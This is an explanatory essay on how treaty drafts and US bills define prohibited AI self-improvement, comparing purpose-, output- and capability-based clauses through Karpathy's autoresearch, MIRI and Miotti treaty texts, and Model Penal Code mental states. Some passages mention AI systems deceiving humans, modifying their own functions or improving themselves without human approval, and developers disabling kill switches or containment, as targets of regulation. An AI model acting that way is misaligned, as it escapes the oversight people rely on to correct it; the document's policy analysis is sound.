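# Purpose-based, output-based and capability-based definitions of prohibited AI self-improvement

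## What is AI self-improvement, and what are the three ways to define a ban on it?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. AI companies already use their own models to do part of their research, and since late 2025 treaty drafters and legislators have proposed limits on the practice. Some proposals only require monitoring, while others would ban it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the US congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

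Drafters of a ban on AI self-improvement can define what it forbids in three ways. A purpose-based definition covers research intended to raise AI capability, whether or not it succeeds. An output-based definition covers activity that raises AI capability, whatever its aim. A capability-based definition covers AI systems able to do AI research at a stated level, even if nobody uses them for it. The choice determines what a prosecutor or inspector has to prove and how much harmless work becomes illegal.

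Automated AI research is research in which AI systems do most of the work of designing, training or improving AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Other sources define these terms more broadly or more narrowly. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up research on AI capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. A ban based on CSET's definition would cover even a programmer who accepts one autocompleted line of training code, while one based on Anthropic's would currently cover nobody, because the company says no such system exists yet.

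### What automated AI research looks like

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, built autoresearch, a small working example of AI self-improvement. It uses an agent, an AI system that writes and runs code without step-by-step instructions. According to VentureBeat, the agent starts with a training script and a fixed computing budget, typically five minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). It reads the script, edits the code to try a possible improvement, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network, and runs the experiment. Then it checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the newly trained model predicts text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else.

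*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that improved training time. When Karpathy applied these changes to a larger, though still fairly small, language model, training sped up by 11 percent.

Kahn adds that this was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a different, much less sophisticated model rather than its own training. The code was also only 630 lines long, orders of magnitude shorter than the code for training a leading model. Karpathy still expects every leading laboratory to do the same thing and calls the remaining difficulty "just engineering". Some critics replied that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of older methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's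 agent can read papers and form hypotheses. The dispute matters for drafting a ban because a loose definition of "AI system" would cover search software that laboratories have run for years.

Anthropic runs a similar loop as a test whenever it releases a model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training gains, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. They are more informative as a comparison between models.

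Self-improvement inside AI laboratories has gone well beyond toy models. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. In the same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Both accounts rely on the companies' assessments of their own work.

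### Why limits on chips do not reach it

Most earlier proposals for restraining AI start from hardware, because chips are physical objects and few factories make them. In November 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, published a draft treaty based on this approach. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

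A cap on computing limits only one of the two factors that determine what a training run achieves. Roughly, the result depends on C × E, where C is the amount of computing and E is the efficiency of the training method. Hardware limits hold C down, but research raises E. If research cut the computing needed for a given performance to a tenth, a lawful run at 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 10²⁵. GPT-4 was the first model to cross 10²⁵, by an estimate MIRI cites. Small improvements could add up to such a cut. If each round of research reduced the computing needed by 11 percent, twenty rounds would bring it to just under a tenth of the original (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.097). This assumes that the gains continue at the same rate and carry over to large models, which a two-day experiment on a small one cannot establish. Still, MIRI gives efficiency gains of this general kind as its reason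 for restricting some research as well as large training runs, and Karpathy's five-minute experiments on a GPU would fall well below the cluster threshold.

Chips still matter because experiments need computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. A hardware cap would therefore probably slow automated research, but it would not stop capability from rising on the permitted chips.

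Legislators also worry that they cannot see the process. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the US government has no reliable way to track how fast laboratories' internal systems are advancing, and that small errors can compound once AI systems train other AI systems. His bill would monitor the practice without banning it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November 2026 and proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the limit could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The urgency of these concerns is disputed. CSET's workshop concluded that highly automated AI research could bring major strategic surprise, but its experts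 disagreed on how likely that is, and some regarded the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### What a legal definition is made of

Criminal lawyers take an offence apart into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures, distinguishes conduct, attendant circumstances and results. Buying a stolen bicycle combines conduct (the buying) with a circumstance (somebody stole the bicycle earlier). Homicide needs a result, a death. On top of these comes the mental element, the state of mind that the law requires for a breach. The Code has four such states, and a legislature can also do without any:

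- *Purpose*: the person's conscious object is to act in this way or to cause this result.
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware of the nature of the conduct and of the circumstances, and is practically certain that the result will follow.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- *Negligence*: the person should be aware of such a risk and fails to notice it, in a gross departure from reasonable care.
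- *Strict liability*, or "absolute liability" in the Code: the prosecutor need not prove any state of mind.

Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the four mental states run from most to least blameworthy, and that their drafters meant them to replace words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. Proof of a more blameworthy state always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, so an AI bill that omitted one by mistake would not create strict liability. Knowledge of a fact includes awareness of a high probability that it is true, unless the person actually believes otherwise. This would matter for a laboratory that suspects what its system can do and prefers not to test it.

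Strict liability offences tend to carry minor penalties. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a state statute modelled on the Code, allows conviction without a guilty mind only for "violations", and requires one of the four mental states for any felony or misdemeanour. A ban on AI research that carried prison terms would normally need a mental element too. The superintelligence bill now before the US House would punish certain reckless breaches with up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

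Automated research fits this scheme awkwardly. The Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement, so an AI agent that thinks of an experiment is not an offender. The prosecutor has to find a human or a company that started the agent, or that failed to stop it despite a legal duty to do so. The prosecutor then has to prove that defendant's state of mind, even though the defendant may never have heard of the particular change that worked.

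### Proof in court and proof between states

A criminal statute binds people and companies. In American courts, the prosecutor must prove every element of the offence to a judge or jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The defendant has the burden of proof only on limited points. For example, under the Code, a laboratory that relied on a mistaken official ruling that its research was lawful would have to prove that defence by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

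A treaty binds governments, and the accuser is usually another government. Under MIRI's draft, a state has five days to respond to an inquiry about a suspected breach. States can also request challenge inspections, in which neutral inspectors examine a facility at short notice, subject to approval by an Executive Council. If the Council confirms a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by unanimous consensus, so an accused member could apparently block a finding against itself. Alternatively, signatories may take protective measures if there is "credible evidence" that someone is attempting to develop superintelligence. These measures begin with trade restrictions and extend, as a last resort, to targeted military action. This standard of proof is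 far lower than a criminal court's, and the consequences could be much graver.

Under MIRI's draft, a state must neither conduct prohibited training or research nor permit it within its jurisdiction, so an accusing government has to show only that the prohibited activity took place, not who carried it out. Even that may be hard. Anthropic treats detecting a breach as a lower standard than verifying that everyone has stopped, but considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many ordinary uses.

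MIRI's draft requires every signatory to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, so the same definition may have to work for both inspectors who rely on fragments of intelligence and prosecutors who must convince a jury.

### Three model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, and no bill contains them in this form. Each isolates one way of defining the ban.

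- *Clause P* (purpose-based): No person may use an AI system in research whose purpose is to raise AI capability.
- *Clause O* (output-based): No person may cause or allow any activity of an AI system that raises AI capability by more than a stated amount.
- *Clause C* (capability-based): No person may develop, hold or run an AI system able to do AI research at a stated level.

In a treaty, "no person may" would become a promise by each state not to carry out or permit the prohibited act. A capability gain is a measured increase in what an AI system can do, or a decrease in the computing needed to reach the same performance.

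| Clause | Conduct | Circumstance | Result | Mental element | Element that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Using an AI system in research | None beyond the conduct | None | Purpose of raising capability | Mental element |
| O | Causing or allowing an AI system's activity | None beyond the conduct | Gain above the stated amount | For the drafter to choose | Result |
| C | Developing, holding or running a system | The system can do AI research at the stated level | None | For the drafter to choose | Circumstance |

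Karpathy's experiment would breach the three clauses at different times, if at all. He set an agent to work on improving the training of a language model, so he would have breached clause P when the first experiment began, even if all 700 had failed. Under clause O, he would breach the ban only if the gain exceeded the limit in the statute. An 11 percent speed-up would breach a limit of 5 percent but not one of 20 percent. Clause C would apply before any experiment began, provided his coding agent met the stated level. It would also apply to everyone else with the same agent, including those who use it to build websites. Under the Code, possession counts as an act if the possessor knows they control the thing for long enough to give it up, so merely keeping such a system on a server could be an offence.

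A definition is over-inclusive when it covers conduct the drafter meant to allow, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct the drafter meant to ban. Suppose the drafter wants to ban AI systems from increasing the capability of the most powerful models faster than people can check the results. Kahn mentions that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on a model trained on internal company data, and reported a 19 percent performance gain after 37 experiments. This is far from what the drafter wants to ban, but clause P covers it and clause O may well cover it too. Each clause can also be under-inclusive. Clause P misses an engineer who asks an agent only to cut the electricity bill and gets a better training method as a by-product. Clause O misses a long series of gains that each stay below the limit, unless the drafter adds them together. Clause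 C misses a group of weaker systems that reach the stated level only in combination.

The drafter of clause O or clause C can trade one failing against the other by changing a numerical limit. A higher limit in clause O allows more ordinary tuning but also larger gains. Clause P has no numerical limit, and how much it prohibits depends on what a court or an inspector will accept as proof of purpose.

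## What do the treaty drafts and bills written so far prohibit?

Private authors have drafted treaties against dangerous AI since at least 2023, and members of the US Congress followed with bills in September 2026. None of these texts is in force. Most of them prohibit AI systems that are too large or too capable, so they are closest to clause C. Two related treaty drafts also restrict research, whether a human or an AI system does it. None of the published wording makes it an offence simply to use an AI system for AI research.

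### A cap on computing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the oldest of these texts and contains the clearest output-based definition. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as advances in AI algorithms, architectures or techniques "that lead to" either a reduction in the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI or an improvement in what AI can do. The researchers' aim makes no difference. If a team only wanted to save electricity but its method also makes training cheaper, it has made an algorithmic improvement. Failed attempts to design a better architecture don't count.

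However, none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. States would instead have to prohibit anyone from developing, transferring, holding or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10²⁴ floating-point operations of training. For systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, developers and users would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as information security requirements and outside audits. Miotti describes computing as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The cap is therefore a version of clause C with a proxy threshold, an easily measured quantity used in place of the capabilities themselves.

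The draft also bans artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) of any size. It defines AGI as performing at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and ASI as exceeding human performance in most or all domains. It lists AI development among the domains in which a superintelligence might excel, but does not require it. A system that did AI research better than any human but was mediocre at everything else would therefore probably fall outside both definitions. It might still come under a catch-all for other "highly dangerous" systems, which the draft defines only as those that pose severe risks to global or national security.

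The cap would permit the 700 five-minute experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one experiment on one chip takes up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. All 700 take about 2 × 10²⁰, which is below even the lower threshold. But the agent that designs the experiments runs on a large language model, and the draft would make it illegal to use or even keep a model on the scale of GPT-4, which is above 10²⁵ operations. The draft would therefore stop today's automated research by banning the agent, but it would permit the same research once a model below 10²⁴ operations could do it.

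Miotti expects the cap to become too high over time, since better algorithms reduce the computing that a dangerous system needs. The draft therefore provides for a conference in Geneva, at least once a year, to review the thresholds. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, the conference would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations to keep capability at the same level. If automated research doubled efficiency every three months, the cap would be sixteen times too high by each annual meeting. Lowering the cap would also make existing models above the new limit illegal, because the ban covers possession and use, and the draft has no exemption for models that were lawful when they were trained.

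### Drafts that restrict research

The treaty draft published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, goes further by restricting the research itself. Its wording mixes all three kinds of definition.

Under *Article I*, a state must not "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence (ASI). The words "seek to" are purpose-based, since a state can seek ASI without coming close to building it. The same article forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", on the grounds that nobody knows how much more progress would be needed to produce it. This second prohibition depends on what an activity leads to, and "materially" is not defined.

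Article II defines superintelligence itself by ability, as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test that directly, so the article adds a presumption. If AI development breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the ISIA, the treaty's international agency, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". To establish the forbidden purpose, an accusing state would have to show only that a developer exceeded a limit without permission. A company that trained an oversized translation model without a permit would count as trying to build superintelligence, and the article does not provide for any evidence to the contrary.

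The rules on research are in *Article VIII*. It opens with the words "For the purpose of", but the purpose in question is the treaty's own, which is to prevent certain research. The researcher's aim plays no part. Five categories count as Restricted Research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (the most advanced ones) "that would improve model capabilities", or that would make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI
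- decentralised training, and training methods suited to consumer hardware
- computer-based approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first category comes closest to a ban on self-improvement. The second and third are defined mainly by topic, unlike any of the three model clauses. Studying an alternative to machine learning therefore counts as Restricted Research even if the work has no prospect of raising capability and nobody hopes it will. None of the five categories depends on who or what does the work, so the same rules apply to a mathematician working by hand and an AI agent running 700 experiments.

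"Would improve model capabilities" is a forecast of what a method would do if somebody used it. Clause P depends instead on what the researcher wanted, and clause O on a measured gain. An engineer who devised a faster optimiser for some other purpose could fall into the first category before anyone had trained a model with it. A team that tried to raise capability with a hopeless method would fall outside it.

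The forecast is hardest to make for the kind of research that AI agents do, which consists of many small experiments. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, a success rate of just under 3 percent. Any single change would probably not improve anything, but the whole run almost certainly would. If every experiment had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n experiments would be 1 − (680/700)ⁿ, which passes one half at the 24th experiment and reaches about 94 percent at the 100th. Real experiments are not independent, because the agent builds on its earlier successes, but whether the research "would improve" a model still depends on whether the inspector assesses a single experiment or the whole run. The article doesn't specify which, and it sets no minimum improvement.

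The definition of a method in *Article II* includes architectures, optimisers, the selection and generation of training data, and post-training (any training after a model's initial training). It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. An agent that became more capable by rewriting its own instructions or building better software tools would therefore seem to fall outside the first category. Miotti, by contrast, treats new prompting techniques as progress that the thresholds have to take into account.

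A Research Controls division within the ISIA would classify each Restricted Research activity as either Controlled, which means that states must monitor it and open it to the division's review, or Banned, which means that they must prevent it. The division would also interpret these categories, answer researchers' questions about their boundaries, and modify both the definition of Restricted Research and the line between Controlled and Banned, following a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty. Until the division has classified something, *Article VIII* bans no particular research. The ban is therefore easy to update as methods change, but a state that signs the treaty cannot know from the text which work it has agreed to outlaw.

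States must not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, and under the article, funding, hosting, teaching and publishing all count as ways of doing so. A cloud provider could cause a breach by renting chips to an agent that does the research, and a lecturer could cause one by explaining the results. In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise a constitutional question that dates back to nuclear secrets, according to a note to the article. Under the "born secret" doctrine, certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing a piece on the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of speech.

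MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, follows a similar plan. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² operations and the prohibited level of 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also restrict research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" or that makes the agreement harder to verify. Like "materially advance toward", the quoted phrase refers to the direction of research, without specifying a measured gain or anyone's aim. The agreement is narrower in one respect than the book's treaty, which restricts approaches other than machine learning from the outset. The agreement's restrictions start with machine learning and might later extend to other approaches if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

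Miotti's draft and MIRI's agreement both set the upper limit at 10²⁴ operations, but they treat existing models differently. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Miotti's ban on possession and use would cover both models. MIRI's agreement prohibits new training above the limit but preserves access to current AI applications, so today's coding agents would stay in service. It needs research restrictions partly because these agents could otherwise improve the methods for lawful training runs.

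Miotti counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now train large models mostly in 16-bit or lower precision, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation. The book's treaty avoids this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. Their proposed agreement treats automated research as a future danger to prevent and contains no separate rule for it. This approach has become harder to defend since Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development. Scher and colleagues also warn that the agreement could be less effective if governments adopt it after AI capabilities or development methods have advanced.

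### Bills that ban a kind of system

The main proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill they unveiled on 23 September defined superintelligence differently from the announcement.

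*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal or superior to those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The Associated Press received the bill before its release, and its report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also describes a system that exceeds human ability.

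These edits would change what is legal. Suppose a system equals human experts in 60 percent of domains, surpasses them in 30 percent and falls short in the rest. The first wording bans it because it matches or exceeds human performance in 90 percent of domains, which is surely a "broad range". The later wording allows it, unless it could also disempower humanity, because it exceeds human performance in only 30 percent, which is not "most". Developers may already have systems that a prosecutor could try to bring under the first wording, but the later wording leaves them much more room.

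The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" extends the ban to abilities a system does not currently display. A developer could not avoid the ban by switching off an ability that a little more training would restore. The summary does not define how much work counts as easy. The later press release omits the phrase, but a press release only paraphrases a bill.

Both definitions belong to the type of clause C, but neither mentions AI research, which another part of the bill more or less does. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity of systems to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In the press release, Casar described the last of these as the capacity "for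 AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

Modifying its own functions and developing new AI "instead of humans" describe different kinds of system, though Casar seems to treat them as descriptions of a single provision. Karpathy's agent edited the training script of another, simpler model, so it was helping to develop new AI but did not modify its own functions. A personal assistant that rewrites its standing instructions whenever its user complains does, in a sense, modify its own functions, but it produces no new AI. If the bill's test is self-modification, it could ban the assistant and allow the research agent. If the test is developing new AI "instead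 of humans", a court would have to decide how much human involvement keeps a system lawful. On either reading, the ban depends on what a system can do and applies even if nobody uses that ability.

It is also unclear what would happen to a system with a precursor characteristic. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" such capabilities, while according to the summary a new federal agency would supervise their removal. A laboratory might therefore be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden ability, but the summary provides for superintelligence to be destroyed.

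The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the agency, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, has rules and review procedures in place. Neither the one-page summary nor the later press release defines "advanced". After the pause, according to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The plans would matter more for controlling self-improvement, because a laboratory could use an unreleased model to build the next one before seeking final approval.

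According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In criminal law, an attempt normally requires purpose, at least as regards the conduct. The Standard, however, reports that the 20-year sentence applies to certain reckless breaches. Both accounts could be accurate if the bill punishes attempts as well as reckless breaches. The difference matters to a developer who trains a model, suspects that it might have a banned ability and carries on, because that developer may well be reckless but is hardly attempting to break the law.

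### Self-improvement "without human input"

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which he announced in a CNBC interview on 28 September 2026, addresses self-improvement more directly. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. A new agency would write and enforce safety measures, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report to the agency.

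These are a journalist's words, and the statutory language could differ. Taken literally, they describe another version of clause C ("capable of") with two conditions attached. The first is that the word "and" may require a system to have both abilities, in which case a system that kept improving itself while its objectives stayed fixed would escape the ban. The second is the absence of human input. OpenAI could argue that its "automated research intern" does not qualify because people still direct its work. A laboratory could make the same argument about a more independent system if an employee approved each step with a click. But the wording concerns what the system can do without people, and human supervision does not remove that capability.

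The idea of tying the prohibition to human involvement predates Khanna's plan. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on several red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This condition is stricter than "human input" because it requires approval as well as help. The statement was an appeal to governments and developers and had no legal force.

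Khanna's penalties, as Common Dreams describes them, do not match the ban very closely. They apply to developers who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to those who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system". For the second offence, the developer must presumably know that the system lacks authorisation. Whether the system can improve itself would then matter only to the agency that decides whether to authorise it. If "deploy" means release to customers, a laboratory that ran an unauthorised system only for its own research might avoid the penalties unless it also disabled a safeguard. The penalties would then not cover most of the activity that worries Khanna.

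*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) groups a British bill with the American proposals as an attempt to ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban targets the end product, so it would cover automated research only if its definition of superintelligence, or an additional list like Casar's precursors, included systems developed on the way to superintelligence.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, George Whitesides' bipartisan bill in the House, avoids most of these difficulties because it prohibits nothing. A monitoring law still has to define what to track, but mistakes in the definition are less harmful. If the definition is too broad, a harmless project has to file a report, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill its staff could face prison.

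### Where the proposals stand

Private authors wrote both treaty drafts that restrict research, as well as Miotti's, and none of the three binds any government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they propose a staged version that would build up to it.

According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree even on milder AI rules. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that his government would encourage superintelligence, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary. Some advocates of regulation also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary.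 Others in the industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill only partly addresses this objection, by directing the government to seek such agreements.

The campaign for a ban was still going on in late 2026. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says "it can't wait until 2027". She also has a practical reason for urgency, because bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, possibly with different wording.

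The table sorts the main provisions. "Forecast" marks wording that depends on where research would lead, without a measured gain.

| Text | Operative words | Type | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023), definition of algorithmic improvement | Advances "that lead to" cheaper or more capable AI | O, but no obligation uses it | None |
| Compute-cap treaty, bans | Systems above 10²⁴ operations; AGI and ASI | C, partly through a proxy threshold | None stated |
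| Treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, general ban | "seek to develop" ASI | P, with ASI defined by ability | Purpose, assumed if a developer exceeds the limits without permission |
| Same treaty, general ban | "materially advance toward ASI" | Forecast | None stated |
| Same treaty, research restrictions | "would improve model capabilities" | Forecast; some other categories go by topic | None stated |
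| MIRI's agreement (2025) | Research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence" | Forecast, alongside a cap on training | None stated |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary | "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | C | Attempt in the summary; recklessness in The Standard's report |
| Same bill, precursor characteristics | Capacity to modify its own functions | C | As above |
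| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Capable of improving itself without human input | C | Knowledge, for deploying an unauthorised system |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No ban | None | None |

Each of these provisions lacks the numerical threshold most important to its type of clause. The output-based definition and the forecasts set no minimum gain, so an agent that speeds up training by 0.1% is covered by the same wording as one that doubles training speed. The capability-based bans don't specify a level of ability in AI research. They refer to human performance in general, or to a capacity such as self-modification, which they treat as either present or absent although real systems have it in degrees.

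The treaties also leave the mental element of any offence to each country, because they require states to prevent the prohibited activity by whatever domestic law they choose. One state could require proof that a researcher intended to raise AI capability, while another punished negligence. Both would comply with the treaty, but a laboratory with offices in both countries could lawfully run an experiment in one for which its staff could be imprisoned in the other.

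## What must be proved when the ban turns on purpose?

Clause P forbids using an AI system in research whose purpose is to raise AI capability. It is usually easy to prove that the defendant used an AI system, so a trial would mostly concern what the defendant was trying to achieve.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person's purpose includes results they want only as a means to something else. A laboratory that makes its model smarter to earn more money, or to help with safety research, still has the purpose of raising capability. But suppose a team trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and is practically certain that the training will also make the model better at programming, but doesn't care whether it does. The team does not breach clause P, because it knows about the gain but isn't aiming at it. In England, since *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may find that a defendant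 intended a result he foresaw as virtually certain. A treaty against research "intended" to raise capability could therefore prohibit this team's project in one country and permit it in another.

The main advantage of clause P is that a regulator can enforce it early. If an inspector discovers on the first day that a laboratory has told an agent to find a better training method, the regulator doesn't have to wait for a result, and failed attempts are illegal too. Nobody has to measure capability before and after, or agree on a benchmark. The statute still has to define "capability", because a court cannot decide whether somebody aimed to improve it without knowing what the term covers.

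### How a court would find the purpose

Defendants rarely announce a criminal purpose, so juries infer it from what people did. Suppose a company says it set an agent to cut its electricity bill, but the agent's script keeps every change that lowers the validation loss and discards changes that save power but leave the loss unchanged. The script is much better evidence of the company's aim than what the company says. This kind of inference is unusually easy in automated research, because somebody has to give the agent a goal, and often a numerical score, before it can start. The score isn't conclusive, though, because a team that studies how models learn to deceive might also track validation loss to check that its models train properly.

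An American jury may infer that a laboratory wanted the capability gain its agent produced, but the judge cannot instruct jurors to make that inference. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The US Supreme Court found this instruction unconstitutional because jurors could have taken it to relieve the prosecution of its burden of proof.

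A company has no mind, so the law has to choose whose purpose counts. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. One engineer's purpose could therefore put the company in breach of clause P. The Model Penal Code's usual rule for serious crimes is narrower, making the company guilty only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A laboratory could exploit this by leaving the choice of experiments to junior staff, although managers who suspected the offence and let it continue would still risk a conviction.

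Purpose is also harder to prove when the work is divided. One engineer might build a tool that generates training data, a second might automate the testing, and a third might connect the two to an agent, each with a harmless aim for their own part. American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to show what a company knew, but they have been reluctant to combine several innocent intentions into a criminal one. The prosecutor would need to find someone who understood the whole project and wanted its result.

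The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make proof easier because a prosecutor would not have to show what a manager wanted. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would impose prison terms on certain company decision-makers, and on individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law.

### Mixed aims

AI research rarely has a single aim. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent rewrite its training code because it wants both cheaper safety tests and a stronger next model. Whether it breaches clause P depends on whether the prohibited purpose must be the sole purpose, the main purpose or only one of several, which the clause does not specify.

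If the ban covered only research with the *sole* purpose of raising capability, a laboratory that also wanted cheaper safety tests would have a complete defence. Almost any laboratory could sincerely adopt a second aim of that kind. If raising capability only had to be *one* of the purposes, the laboratory would be guilty even if safety was its main concern. Most companies that use AI agents to improve AI products would be guilty too, since they nearly always hope to make the product more capable.

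American courts have found it difficult to apply a test of *dominant* purpose, though it looks like a reasonable compromise. The Mann Act of 1910 made it a crime to transport women across state lines for the purpose of prostitution. In *Mortensen v. United States* (1944), a couple who ran a brothel in Nebraska had taken two of their employees on holiday to Yellowstone and Salt Lake City, and the women went back to work at the brothel afterwards. The Supreme Court overturned the couple's convictions by five votes to four, because the dominant purpose of the journey, including the return, was an innocent holiday. Several appeals courts later allowed convictions where prostitution was just one of the significant purposes of a trip.

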